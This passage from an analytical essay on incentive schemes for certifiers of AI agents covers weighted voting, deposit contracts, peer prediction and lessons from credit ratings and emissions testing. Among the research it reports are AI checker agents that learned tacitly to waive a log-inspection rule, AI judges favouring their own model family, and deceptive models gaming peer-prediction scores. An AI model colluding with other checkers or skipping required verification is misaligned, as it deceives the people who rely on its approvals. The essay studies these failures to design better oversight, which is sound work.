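Weighted majority can make matters worse if certifiers choose their own cases. Suppose seven honest certifiers have taken on difficult agents and made three mistakes each. Each has a weight of 1/8, so together they have 7/8. An eighth certifier that avoided hard cases still has a weight of 1, so if it lies, it can outvote all seven. Once the lie is discovered, its weight falls to 1/2, which is still enough to outvote any three of them.

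A relying party can reduce the temptation by keeping separate records for different kinds of agent, so that approving agents that buy chairs doesn't improve a certifier's reputation for judging agents that handle secret designs. It can also cap any one certifier's share of the vote. Both measures discard some information about which certifiers are good.

A reputation can also be sold, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer with the ratings still attached. A buyer could take over a reputation that an honest owner built over years and abuse it in an afternoon. Anyone whose reputation is ruined can register a new identity for little more than the transaction fee, so the loss hurts only those who had expected to keep using the old one.

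### When reputation restrains a rating agency

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, studied the same temptation among credit rating agencies. Critics accused the agencies of being deliberately lax about complex securities before the financial crisis, and the agencies replied that they would never risk their reputations.

In the model, investors don't know whether an agency is committed to honest ratings or will inflate them when that is profitable. They trust the agency more when the securities it approved do well, and less when one fails. The agency earns its fee only if its rating is good enough for the issuer to sell the security. An opportunistic agency therefore weighs the fee for approving a bad security now against the income it will lose if investors find out.

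Mathis and colleagues show that reputation restrains a rating agency only if a large enough part of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If those products are its main business, it will sometimes be lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates the rating of every bad product. By then, investors readily believe its approvals, and one more honest refusal would barely improve its reputation.

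A certifier of AI agents is harder to bribe when it earns more from routine work, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose it makes $1 million a year from routine certificates. At a discount rate of 10%, that business is worth about $10 million. If there is a 20% chance that somebody traces a false pass back to the certifier and ruins it, the expected loss from lying is $2 million, so a $3 million bribe is worth taking. If routine work brought in $2 million a year, the expected loss would be $4 million and the certifier would refuse. The chance of discovery matters just as much as the income, and for a quiet data leak it could be well below 20%.

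Other economists have reached different conclusions. In Cole and Cooley's model, in *Rating Agencies*, reputation keeps ratings sound, but issuers distort the information by withholding unwelcome ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, argue that the value of a reputation changes with fees, default rates and competition for analysts, and find that agencies are more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in a boom. Certifiers of AI agents are now entering a boom, and few of them have a long record to lose.

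Mathis and colleagues recommend a "platform-pays" model, in which the issuer pays a central platform, which chooses the rating agency and pays it regardless of the rating. ERC-8004's Validation Registry could work the same way if the relying party or a neutral operator picked the validator, but under the specification the agent's owner picks it.

### Weights learned from agreement alone

All these methods depend on eventually learning which certifiers were right. When nobody knows, one can try to estimate accuracy from how often certifiers agree. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979, for combining the judgements of several doctors. It first treats the majority verdict on each case as the truth and estimates each doctor's error rates from that. It then works out the likely truth again, giving more weight to the doctors who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates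 settle.

The method assumes that the certifiers' errors are independent given the true answer. If some certifiers share a fault, the method can give them more weight because of it. Suppose five certifiers examine the same agents. Three use the same AI model and always give the same verdict, which is wrong 10% of the time. The other two work separately and are each wrong only 5% of the time. The three form a majority on every agent, so the method takes their verdicts as the truth and estimates their error rate at zero. Each of the two better certifiers disagrees with them on 14% of agents, so the method estimates its error rate at 14%. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the three now have all the weight.

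A Sybil attacker could exploit a method that rewards agreement among reviewers. If most of the flagged reviewers on Base really are fakes, such a method would treat the genuine reviewers there as unreliable whenever the two groups rated the same agents.

Test cases with known answers avoid the problem and provide evidence much faster than waiting for failures. If a certifier catches all 29 bad agents that a tester secretly submits, the tester can be 95% confident that it passes fewer than 10% of agents like them. A record of 300 approvals, with no bad agent known to be among them, could not establish that. The tester has to keep the planted agents indistinguishable from real customers and keep inventing new faults, or certifiers will learn to recognise the test.

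## Contracts that set two checkers against each other

A false report damages a certifier's reputation only after somebody discovers it, which may take years. A deposit allows quicker punishment, and the client can use the money to reward whoever exposes the lie. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents such a scheme for cloud computing, where a client pays outside providers to run a large calculation and can't easily check the answer.

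Cryptographic proofs of correctness typically take at least a thousand times as much computing as the calculation itself. Paying three providers and following the majority would probably cost more than running the calculation in-house. Paying two is affordable, and the client only has to compare their answers. But if the two providers agree to return the same invented answer, the client can't detect it by comparing, and both providers save the cost of the work.

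Dong and colleagues analyse three smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. The first is the client's contract with the providers, the second is a secret contract that the providers could use to defeat the first, and the third is a contract from the client that breaks up the secret one.

### Deposits that make honesty pay

Suppose the client pays each provider $10, the calculation costs a provider $6, and a trusted referee would charge $25 to repeat it. Each provider also puts down a $40 deposit. If the answers match, the client pays both providers and returns their deposits. If they differ, the referee repeats the calculation, and a provider with a wrong answer loses its deposit. If only one provider was wrong, $25 of its deposit covers the referee's fee and the other provider gets the remaining $15 as a bonus.

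The table shows each provider's profit in dollars, with A's first:

| | B computes honestly | B returns the agreed false answer |
|---|---|---|
| A computes honestly | 4, 4 | 19, −40 |
| A returns the agreed false answer | −40, 19 | 10, 10 |

A does better by computing honestly, whatever B does. If B is honest, A earns $4 instead of losing $40. If B cheats, A earns $19 instead of $10. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to be honest, meaning that this is the only pair of choices from which neither gains by switching alone. In this prisoner's dilemma, each would earn more if both cheated, but neither can rely on the other to do it.

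The deposit must exceed the cost of the calculation plus the referee's fee, which total $31 here. With a $30 deposit, a provider that betrayed its partner would earn only $9, less than the $10 from going along with the lie, so joint cheating would also be an equilibrium.

### The providers' side contract

The dilemma disappears if the providers can bind themselves to cheat through a side contract. One provider, the leader, pays the other a $2 bribe, and each puts down a second deposit of $60. A provider that fails to return the agreed false answer loses that deposit to the other.

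If both stick to the agreement, the leader earns $8 and the follower $12. A follower that secretly computed the right answer would earn $19 under the client's contract but lose the $60, for a net loss of $41, so both providers now do best by cheating. This works only if the bribe is smaller than the $6 the leader saves by skipping the work and the side deposits outweigh any gain from betrayal.

### A reward for reporting it

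The client could offer a larger bonus for honesty, but the providers could respond with larger side deposits, and this could go on forever. Dong and colleagues instead have the client reward a provider who reports the side contract but continues to follow it.

The follower waits for the leader to sign the side contract, reports it to the client, and then signs too. It returns the agreed false answer under the main contract, so it keeps its side deposit and collects the bribe. Separately, it gives the client the correct answer. The client calls the referee, who finds that both official answers were wrong, and both providers lose their $40 deposits. The client then pays the follower $65 to cover its loss and reward it.

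The follower makes $21, compared with $12 for staying silent, while the leader loses $42. The client collects $80 in deposits and pays $90 to the referee and the follower, so it gets a correct answer for $10. Only the first provider to report gets this deal, and a false accusation against an honest provider costs the accuser $25. A leader who foresees this never proposes the side contract, and both providers compute honestly.

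Competition authorities use a similar method against price-fixing. Motta and Polo (2003) describe an American policy, redesigned in 1993, that lets a colluding firm avoid criminal sanctions by coming forward before an investigation opens, or later if the authorities can't yet prove the collusion. They report that the policy significantly increased the number of cases the authorities opened and successfully concluded.

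Dong and colleagues argue that the providers would gain nothing from another counter-contract, because once the referee steps in, a provider's payoff depends only on its own answer. But their analysis leaves out a side contract that destroys both side deposits whenever the client calls the referee despite matching answers. That contract would turn the follower's $21 profit from reporting into a $39 loss. The client could respond by sometimes calling the referee without a report, but it would have to pay for those calls when both providers had been honest.

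In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also combine deposits with rewards for reporting, in a scheme for robots and vehicles controlled by AI. They expect that colluders may use this kind of threat, demanding collateral from one another and taking it from anyone who reports, so they hide the reporter's identity with anonymous signatures and payments. In their tests, the system worked about as well as one without collusion. But anonymity is little help when there are only two colluders, because the one who didn't report knows who did.

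### Certifiers in place of cloud providers

Suppose the manufacturer offers the same terms, in thousands of dollars, to two certifiers, Alpha and Beta, that examine suppliers' agents. The scheme depends on a referee who can find the right answer by repeating the calculation, but certification has no calculation to repeat. The referee would be a third examiner, who might miss the same leak as Alpha and Beta. Two honest certifiers can also disagree, and the one that made the mistake would lose its deposit as if it had cheated.

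Dong and colleagues also assume that a provider is unlikely to guess the right answer, but a certifier can usually be right by passing every agent untested. Suppose again that one agent in ten is bad, a certifier that tests makes independent errors at the rates in the first section, and the referee is never wrong. Alpha's average profit per agent is then:

| | Beta tests | Beta passes everything |
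|---|---|---|
| Alpha tests | $2,200 | $3,100 |
| Alpha passes everything | $6,200 | $10,000 |

The $40,000 deposits are no longer enough to make honest testing an equilibrium, which now requires deposits above about $129,000. Passing everything also remains an equilibrium until deposits exceed about $193,000. With a fallible referee, the deposits would probably need to be even higher.

Certifiers in a small market also meet repeatedly. In the cloud example, providers that cheat together earn $10 each time. A provider that betrays its partner earns $19 once and then, if the partner never trusts it again, $4 each time. Cheating together can therefore last without any side contract if, after each job, the chance of another on the same terms is at least 60%. Dong and colleagues leave repeated dealings to future work.

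Finally, the contracts assume that no outside money enters the game. The proposed remedy is to require larger deposits to offset any outside gain from cheating, but a supplier that bribes both certifiers puts neither deposit at risk, because their approvals match and nobody calls the referee. Larger deposits help only if they also fund a larger reward for reporting, and that reward must exceed the supplier's bribe.

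### Two supervisors and a bribe

In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) model an employer who hires two supervisors to examine a worker. The worker hides a profitable secret and may bribe the supervisors to keep quiet. If only one supervisor tells the truth, the employer rewards that supervisor and punishes the other. Kofman and Lawarrée calculate how large the reward must be to deter collusion.

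Suppose approval is worth $1 million to the supplier of a leaky agent. The supplier has to bribe both certifiers, so it can offer each at most $500,000. If the punishment is at least as large as the bribe, a certifier gains nothing by lying when the other tells the truth. If the reward is larger than the bribe, a certifier does better by telling the truth when the other lies. So a reward and a punishment of $600,000 each would be enough. But the reward shouldn't exceed $1 million, because the supplier and one certifier could then profit by staging an exposure and sharing the reward.

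In the model, the employer can afford the reward because it recovers the worker's hidden profit when it learns the truth. The manufacturer recovers nothing when it learns that an agent leaks, so it would have to pay the reward from the other certifier's deposit or its own funds.

The result also assumes that both supervisors learn the truth without effort or error, obtain evidence that proves it, and cannot frame an innocent worker. Kofman and Lawarrée add that the employer must keep the supervisors from communicating, and that collusion is more likely if the game is repeated. They consider this reasonable for a government or large company that can choose from many supervisors, but few markets for certifying AI agents are that large.

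Two supervisors are expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée also ask whether the employer could send the second one only some of the time, after the first has reported nothing wrong. They find that even an unlimited punishment can't rule out collusion if the employer always tells supervisors whether they are first or second, or never tells them. When each supervisor expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to be punished.

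The solution is to tell the second supervisor only sometimes that they are second. A supervisor who knows that the first has already lied can collect the reward safely, so the worker would have to offer them a bribe at least as large as the reward. The first supervisor and the worker don't know whether they will face such a supervisor. Suppose $1 million is at stake, and the manufacturer sends a second certifier to half of the approved agents and tells half of these certifiers that they are second. Under Kofman and Lawarrée's conditions, a $900,000 reward prevents collusion if the punishment exceeds $2.1 million. Saving on examinations therefore requires much larger rewards and punishments.

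*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) proposes dividing regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators, so that each has less freedom to strike a corrupt deal. Kofman and Lawarrée, discussing an earlier version, explain that information has increasing returns in such deals, so a regulator that knows everything about a firm has disproportionately more to sell than one that knows only part. Laffont and Martimort's result holds only if regulators limit themselves to offers that the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances.

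The manufacturer could apply this by having Alpha test how an agent behaves in conversation while Beta inspects its logs. Neither could then sell a complete approval. But Dong's contracts depend on comparing two certifiers' answers to the same question, and the manufacturer could no longer make that comparison. A bribe to Beta alone could hide a leak that is visible only in the logs.

### Agreeing without exchanging a message

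Alpha and Beta can pass everything without a side contract. If the manufacturer pays them whenever their verdicts match, each can say "pass" and expect the other to do the same, because "pass" is usually correct and pleases the supplier. This tacit collusion leaves no message or side payment for anyone to report.

In game theory, a focal point is an obvious choice that lets people coordinate without talking. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people in games that call for this kind of coordination. Cahyono (2026) reports in *Sticky Collusion* that, in that research, models from the same family settled on the same choice more often when they couldn't communicate. Two certifiers that use related models might therefore find it easier to collude tacitly, besides being more likely to make the same innocent mistakes.

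### Paying for verdicts that predict other verdicts

Peer prediction tries to reward honest reports when nobody knows the truth. Instead of paying certifiers for agreeing, it pays each one according to how much its verdict helps a forecaster predict another certifier's verdict on the same agent. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied to language models, Alpha's score is

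log P(Beta's verdict, given Alpha's) − log P(Beta's verdict).

P is the forecaster's probability for the verdict Beta actually gave. Suppose the forecaster knows the certifiers' error rates and that one agent in ten is bad. It puts the chance that Beta refuses the agent at 13.5% before seeing Alpha's verdict, and at 61.7% if Alpha refuses. If both refuse, Alpha scores log(0.617/0.135) = 1.52, using natural logarithms. If both pass the agent, Alpha scores only 0.08, because Beta was likely to pass it anyway. If they disagree, Alpha scores −0.81.

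Two certifiers that test honestly average 0.11. If Alpha passes everything while Beta tests, Alpha averages −0.04. If both pass everything and the forecaster knows it, Alpha's verdict adds no information and both score zero.

Passing everything is still an equilibrium. When Beta always passes, nothing Alpha reports can improve the forecast, so Alpha would score zero whether or not it tested, and testing would cost it money. Economists call such an equilibrium uninformative. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays better, but this doesn't guarantee that certifiers will be honest.

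Their proof also assumes that participants already know their own answers, whereas a certifier has to pay to find out. If a test costs $6,000 and Beta tests honestly, Alpha prefers testing to passing everything only when each point is worth more than about $41,000.

Certifiers could even earn more by agreeing on something irrelevant. If both refused every agent with an odd registration number and approved the rest, each verdict would predict the other perfectly. If half the numbers were odd, the average score would be log 2 = 0.69, six times the score for honest testing. The proof excludes this by assuming that each report depends only on the participant's own answer. In practice, both certifiers might judge agents by an easily visible feature, such as the supplier's size, without discussing it.

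Qiu and colleagues tested mixtures of honest and deceptive models, though their theorems don't cover collusion. In one test with four participants, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when they were in the minority, and better when they made up at least half of the group. With a much smaller model as the forecaster, honest models still scored better when the group was evenly split, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. A manufacturer could not safely rely on peer prediction if it suspected that most of its certifiers were colluding.

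### Do AI judges favour their relatives?

A certifier's AI model might favour a supplier's agent without any bribe. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers written by other models from those families. Across 9,312 judgements, each family's answers received more support from the judge in that family than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

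A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better, so it is important to compare how different judges rate the same family's answers. When Awuni and colleagues compared each judge's ratings of its own family with its ratings of other families, the apparent favouritism mostly tracked the quality of the answers. Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, but comparing different judges on the same family's answers showed a bias of 7.6 points for both.

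The bias may come largely from familiarity. Text from a judge's own model family was easier for it to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Hiding the name of an agent's maker may therefore not remove the bias, because the judge could still respond to a familiar style.

Other studies have found a less consistent pattern. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), three judges scored about 450 transcripts on a five-point scale. Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points above the rest, but GPT and Gemini also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35, so the researchers attributed the gap to quality. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for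 a judge's own family. The study used the lower of two judges' scores, so neither judge could inflate a result alone.

Favouritism of this kind doesn't require coordination. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines models' regard for one another but leaves open how far this regard makes collusion possible.

### AI checkers that learn to waive a rule

Cahyono's experiment comes closer to tacit collusion. Two AI agents repeatedly checked each other's assessments of computer code. An agent was allowed to accept the other's work only after seeing the complete log of its tests, but each message could hold only 200 characters, far too few for a log. Some pairs were also rewarded for correct verdicts, and the correct verdict was usually to accept. Pairs that never received a reward always followed the rule and rejected the work. With the reward, many pairs started accepting each other's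 summaries, and 36 of the 45 pairs that Cahyono studied further started doing so without an explicit agreement.

Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two rounds, then tried various ways of ending the habit. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
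| Reward stopped, and agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for replacing one agent are misleading because, although the newcomer always refused, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. While the reward continued, collusion often returned, even when the newcomer was a different model. If a manufacturer replaced only one of two colluding AI certifiers, the other might therefore lead the newcomer to collude too.

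This is weaker than collusion on a false report, because the agents were not knowingly approving faulty work. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faults in one agent's work, the other accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. All the main results also come from one kind of task, and Cahyono studied only pairs that had already formed the habit.

Still, the same cause could easily arise in certification. If a standard requires certifiers to inspect complete logs that suppliers won't release, certifiers may learn to accept summaries so they can keep working. In Cahyono's experiment, supplying the logs stopped this habit without anyone having to catch a violation first.

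## Credit ratings and vehicle inspections: whether competition lowers standards

Certifiers can also become lenient without colluding, because each wants to keep its customers. Economists have studied this problem most closely in credit ratings. A company or government that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate them, on a scale from AAA for the safest to D for bonds already in default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. A rating of BBB− or better makes a bond investment grade, and many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to hold anything lower. A high rating therefore makes borrowing cheaper for the issuer, whether or not the rating is accurate.

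Credit rating agencies used to charge investors, but they switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying (Becker and Milbourn, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, 2011). Politicians and regulators have often called for more competition among the agencies, but economic theory gives reasons to expect either better or worse ratings as a result.

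### How a rival can make certificates more informative

A certifier with no competitors may tell buyers very little, as Lizzeri found in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999). In a range of markets, such a certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a product exceeds a minimum standard.

Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $1 million, all values are equally common, and only the sellers know what their products are worth. A lone certifier gives the same certificate to every product worth more than $0. Buyers pay the average, $500,000, for a certified product and nothing for an uncertified one, which they assume is worthless. Every seller is therefore willing to pay nearly $500,000 for a certificate that gives buyers almost no information.

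Lizzeri shows that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know. A rival certifier could attract the sellers of the best products by reporting exactly what each product is worth. The sellers of the next-best products would then want exact reports too, because buyers would otherwise assume their products were the worst of those left.

The argument depends on certifiers sticking to the disclosure policy they announce. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) objects that rating agencies make no such commitment, and that only the fear of losing their reputation keeps them accurate. So competition might push certifiers of AI agents to publish detailed test results instead of just a pass, but this would help the manufacturer only if suppliers couldn't buy false results.

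### Why honest certifiers may need high fees

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a market in which sellers can offer certifiers bribes. Buyers learn what a product is worth after they buy it and never again trust a certifier that lied, so a certifier has to weigh a bribe against all the future fees it would lose.

Suppose certifiers in the same market report exact values and charge a fee of p, as a fraction of the best product's value. Only sellers whose products are worth more than 2p gain from certification. Uncertified products are then worth p on average, so buyers pay p for them. The seller of a worthless product could gain up to 1 − p from a false top grade, which sets the largest bribe. If testing costs nothing, honest certification earns p(1 − 2p) per product, averaged over all products.

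If N certifiers share the customers equally, Strausz's condition for honesty becomes

(δ / (1 − δ)) · p(1 − 2p) / N ≥ 1 − p,

where δ is the value today of $1 that arrives one sale later. The left side is the certifier's future income from honest work and the right side is the bribe. With δ = 0.95 and a best product worth $1 million, the condition gives:

| Certifiers sharing the market | Lowest fee that keeps them honest |
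|---|---|
| 1 | $56,000 |
| 2 | $122,000 |
| 3 | $220,000 |
| 4 | No fee is high enough |

Each additional certifier leaves the others with fewer future customers to lose, while the bribe stays almost as large. A higher fee compensates for this only up to a point, because it also drives customers away. Strausz concludes that price competition will end with one certifier serving the whole market, since it can stay honest at a lower fee than several could.

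Even a monopoly certifier may have to charge more than its profit-maximising fee to discourage bribery. A higher fee leaves more good products uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified products and so reduces what a bad seller would gain by bribing. Strausz also questions the American law that separated auditing from consulting after the Enron accounting scandal. The law was meant to protect auditors' independence, but it also removed income that auditors would have risked losing by being dishonest.

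The result depends on buyers quickly discovering every lie, which is unlikely with a quiet data leak. Strausz also assumes that each seller uses at most one certifier. If every manufacturer demanded certificates from the same two certifiers, neither would lose customers to the other, and a dishonest supplier would have to divide its bribe between them, but honest suppliers would have to pay two fees. If suppliers could choose any two of ten certifiers, each certifier would again have only a fifth of the market on average.

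Competition can also lower quality without bribes. In a model by Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, competing agencies cut their fees, put in less effort and make more mistakes. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) examines the trade-off between an agency's reputation and its fees, and finds that an agency inflates ratings more when it has competitors than when it is a monopolist.

### Picking the best of several honest ratings

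Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so their payments alone can't explain why ratings became inflated shortly before the financial crisis of 2008. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed in 2009 that the growing complexity of securities triggered the inflation. In their model, every agency gives an honest, unbiased forecast, but the issuer can collect several and publish the most favourable. The issuer gains little from this choice for a simple bond, because the agencies nearly agree, but gains more for a complicated bundle of mortgages, about which they disagree more.

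By a rough calculation, if agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher of two ratings is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest of three by 0.85. For a simple bond whose rating errors have a standard deviation of half a notch (a notch is one step on the rating scale), picking the highest of three ratings adds 0.4 notches. For a complex security with a standard deviation of three notches, it adds 2.5. These increases are smaller if the agencies' errors are correlated, because the issuer then has less varied ratings to choose from.

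Investors could correct for this bias if they knew about it. Skreta and Veldkamp's result depends on some investors not knowing about it, and so does the result of Bolton and colleagues, who call them trusting investors. One example of a trusting investor is a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on how the fund's investments perform.

Bolton and colleagues add agencies that can lie. The issuer sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published, so an agency that proposes a bad rating may earn nothing. The agency will inflate the rating if the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. Two agencies could give investors more information than one, but they also give the issuer a second chance at a good rating. Across a broad range of conditions, the harm from this shopping outweighs the extra information, so the market works better with a single agency.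 Agencies inflate ratings most in booms, when more investors take ratings at face value and fewer bad securities fail, and for issuers that bring them a lot of business.

*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) argues that rating shopping can do harm even when every investor is sophisticated. If investors can't tell which agencies an issuer approached, they don't know whether it is hiding a bad rating. They allow for this on average, but they learn less from the published ratings about any particular investment, so some money goes to the wrong projects. When a rating is known to exist, the issuer has to disclose it, because investors would otherwise suspect it was bad.

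The manufacturer should therefore ask a supplier to name every certifier that has tested its agent and to share every result. A public record of test requests, like the one ERC-8004 provides for, would make the answer easier to check.

Bolton and colleagues recommend requiring issuers to pay for ratings in advance and to disclose all of them. In their model, advance payment alone removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating but still lets the issuer hide a bad one. An agency that is paid regardless of what it finds may put less work into its analysis, so they also suggest that regulators oversee its methods. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main agencies required only advance payment.

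### What happened when Fitch grew

Fitch was a small agency until new managers rebuilt it from 1989 onwards, partly by merging with rivals. In the median industry, it issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences between industries to study how S&P and Moody's responded to competition.

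As Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry grew, the older agencies' ratings there rose and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was at the 25th percentile, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. At the 75th percentile, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

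Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for some other reason, so Becker and Milbourn controlled for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year. Fitch's growth was unrelated to profits or to demand for borrowing. Default had not become harder to predict in general, since financial ratios from company accounts still predicted it as well as before. Becker and Milbourn also repeated the analysis using only the growth they could predict from Fitch's share in 1995.

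S&P and Moody's rated practically every corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. An issuer could add a rating from Fitch but couldn't avoid theirs, so certifier shopping can't explain the decline. Becker and Milbourn think the older agencies had less future income to protect, as in Strausz's model. If so, competition can lower standards even when customers can't avoid a strict certifier.

In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding, arguing that unobserved features of the industries distorted it. After adjusting for those features, they find no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

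Evidence from other ratings is also mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which S&P made insurance company ratings more informative by entering a market with one established agency. For government bonds between 2000 and 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. The number of agencies may matter less than how a new one wins customers.

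In a 2007 memorandum, Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, suggested that competition may penalise good ratings. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), which discusses the memorandum, quotes a complaint that in some sectors issuers hire whichever agency requires the smallest cushion against losses for its highest rating. The issuer of a complex security can adjust that cushion until the security just passes, and a supplier could similarly adjust an AI agent until it just passes a certifier's test.

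### An entrant that investors pay

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, earns its money from investors instead of issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, compared S&P's ratings of the same firms before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them, in a sample of 588 firms between 1999 and 2011. Xia judged the accuracy of S&P's ratings by comparing them with a standard estimate of each firm's probability of default, calculated from financial data.

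After Egan-Jones arrived, S&P's ratings responded three times as strongly to changes in credit risk, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 summary of the paper. To test whether investors learned anything from rating changes, Xia also measured how the market reacted in the three days around each announcement. S&P's downgrades produced a larger fall in prices than before, while the reaction to upgrades was not statistically significant.

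The improvement seems to have occurred only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than S&P's, which suggests that S&P was not simply copying its new competitor. A lower rating from an agency with nothing to gain from pleasing the issuer could embarrass S&P if the issuer later got into trouble. By contrast, another agency that issuers pay has little reason to be the first to report bad news.

This result comes from one entrant, Egan-Jones, and later work on it is less favorable. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared its ratings with those of the three large agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and at best equally accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often, with fewer sudden drops of several notches. An entrant can therefore improve an established certifier's work without doing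 better work itself.

Investors may also want a flattering rating, for example if they already own the bond and a downgrade would lower its price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, though scrutiny by a company's other investors can counteract this.

The manufacturer could pay for certification itself, but should consider which department orders it. The security department would probably want a strict certifier because it would suffer from a leak. The purchasing department might prefer one that quickly approved the cheapest supplier.

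### Garages that test their customers' cars

Few drivers want an accurate emissions test, because failing means a repair bill and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people. In New York State, private garages carry out these tests and the state limits what they can charge, so they can't easily compete on price but can attract customers by being lenient.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars considerably more often. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. New garages seem to have used leniency to break into the market.

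The study is observational, so differences between neighbourhoods could account for part of the pattern. But cleaner cars can't easily explain why a garage loses customers after it fails a car, and that loss is direct evidence of an incentive to be lenient. Vehicle inspections also resemble AI certification more than corporate bond ratings do in one respect, because a driver can avoid a strict garage altogether, whereas a bond issuer can't avoid S&P.

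Browser makers can partly prevent this with website certificates by refusing to recognise a lax authority, which gives websites a reason to avoid such an authority. Drivers have no similar reason to avoid a lax garage as long as the state accepts its certificates.

### When a third rating breaks the tie

Until July 2005, the investment bank Lehman Brothers used the lower of the S&P and Moody's ratings to decide whether a bond belonged in its investment-grade index, so both agencies had to rate the bond investment grade (a 2-of-2 rule). Lehman then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings, which made it a 2-of-3 rule. A bond that only one of S&P and Moody's rated investment grade could now qualify if Fitch did too.

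Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), in *Tiebreaker*, found that such a third rating mattered mainly for deciding whether a bond counted as investment grade under investors' rules and regulations, and added little information about the risk of default. A third certifier can therefore change the result of a vote without adding much information.

The study found less evidence of ratings shopping. Fitch's ratings were higher on average than those of the other two agencies, but, as Becker and Milbourn summarise the study, investors did not demand less interest when Fitch added a higher rating. Fitch's new ratings also did not tend to be higher right at the investment-grade boundary, where a generous rating would have been most valuable. This fits a market in which the other two agencies publish their ratings anyway. Shopping is easier with structured products (securities built from bundles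 of loans) because the issuer can withhold the information an unwanted agency would need.

### Requiring two ratings

Since June 2013, European Union law has required an issuer that wants a structured product rated to hire at least two agencies, which must work independently of each other and can't belong to the same group. The issuer must also consider hiring an agency with no more than 10% of the market, but doesn't have to hire one.

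The effect of the 2013 law is hard to isolate because many issuers already had a reason to get a second rating. From March 2010, the European Central Bank accepted newly issued asset-backed securities, a common kind of structured product, as collateral from banks only if the securities had two sufficiently high ratings.

Some evidence supports requiring more than one rating. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that structured securities rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. Their issuers may have published the only good rating they could get. Requiring two ratings makes that harder, but the issuer still chooses both agencies.

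This choice matters a great deal. Suppose again that each certifier passes 10% of bad agents. A supplier must show two approvals, but it can apply to as many certifiers as it likes and hide the refusals:

| How the two approvals arise | False passes, independent errors | False passes, half from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral party picks both certifiers | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| The supplier tries three certifiers | 2.8% | 5.8% |
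| The supplier tries five certifiers | 8.1% | 7.4% |

A supplier that can try five certifiers is almost as likely to get two approvals for a bad agent as it would be to get one from a single assigned certifier, because the 2-of-2 rule has in effect become 2-of-5. The table assumes that certifiers don't relax their standards to attract suppliers, so the true figures could be higher.

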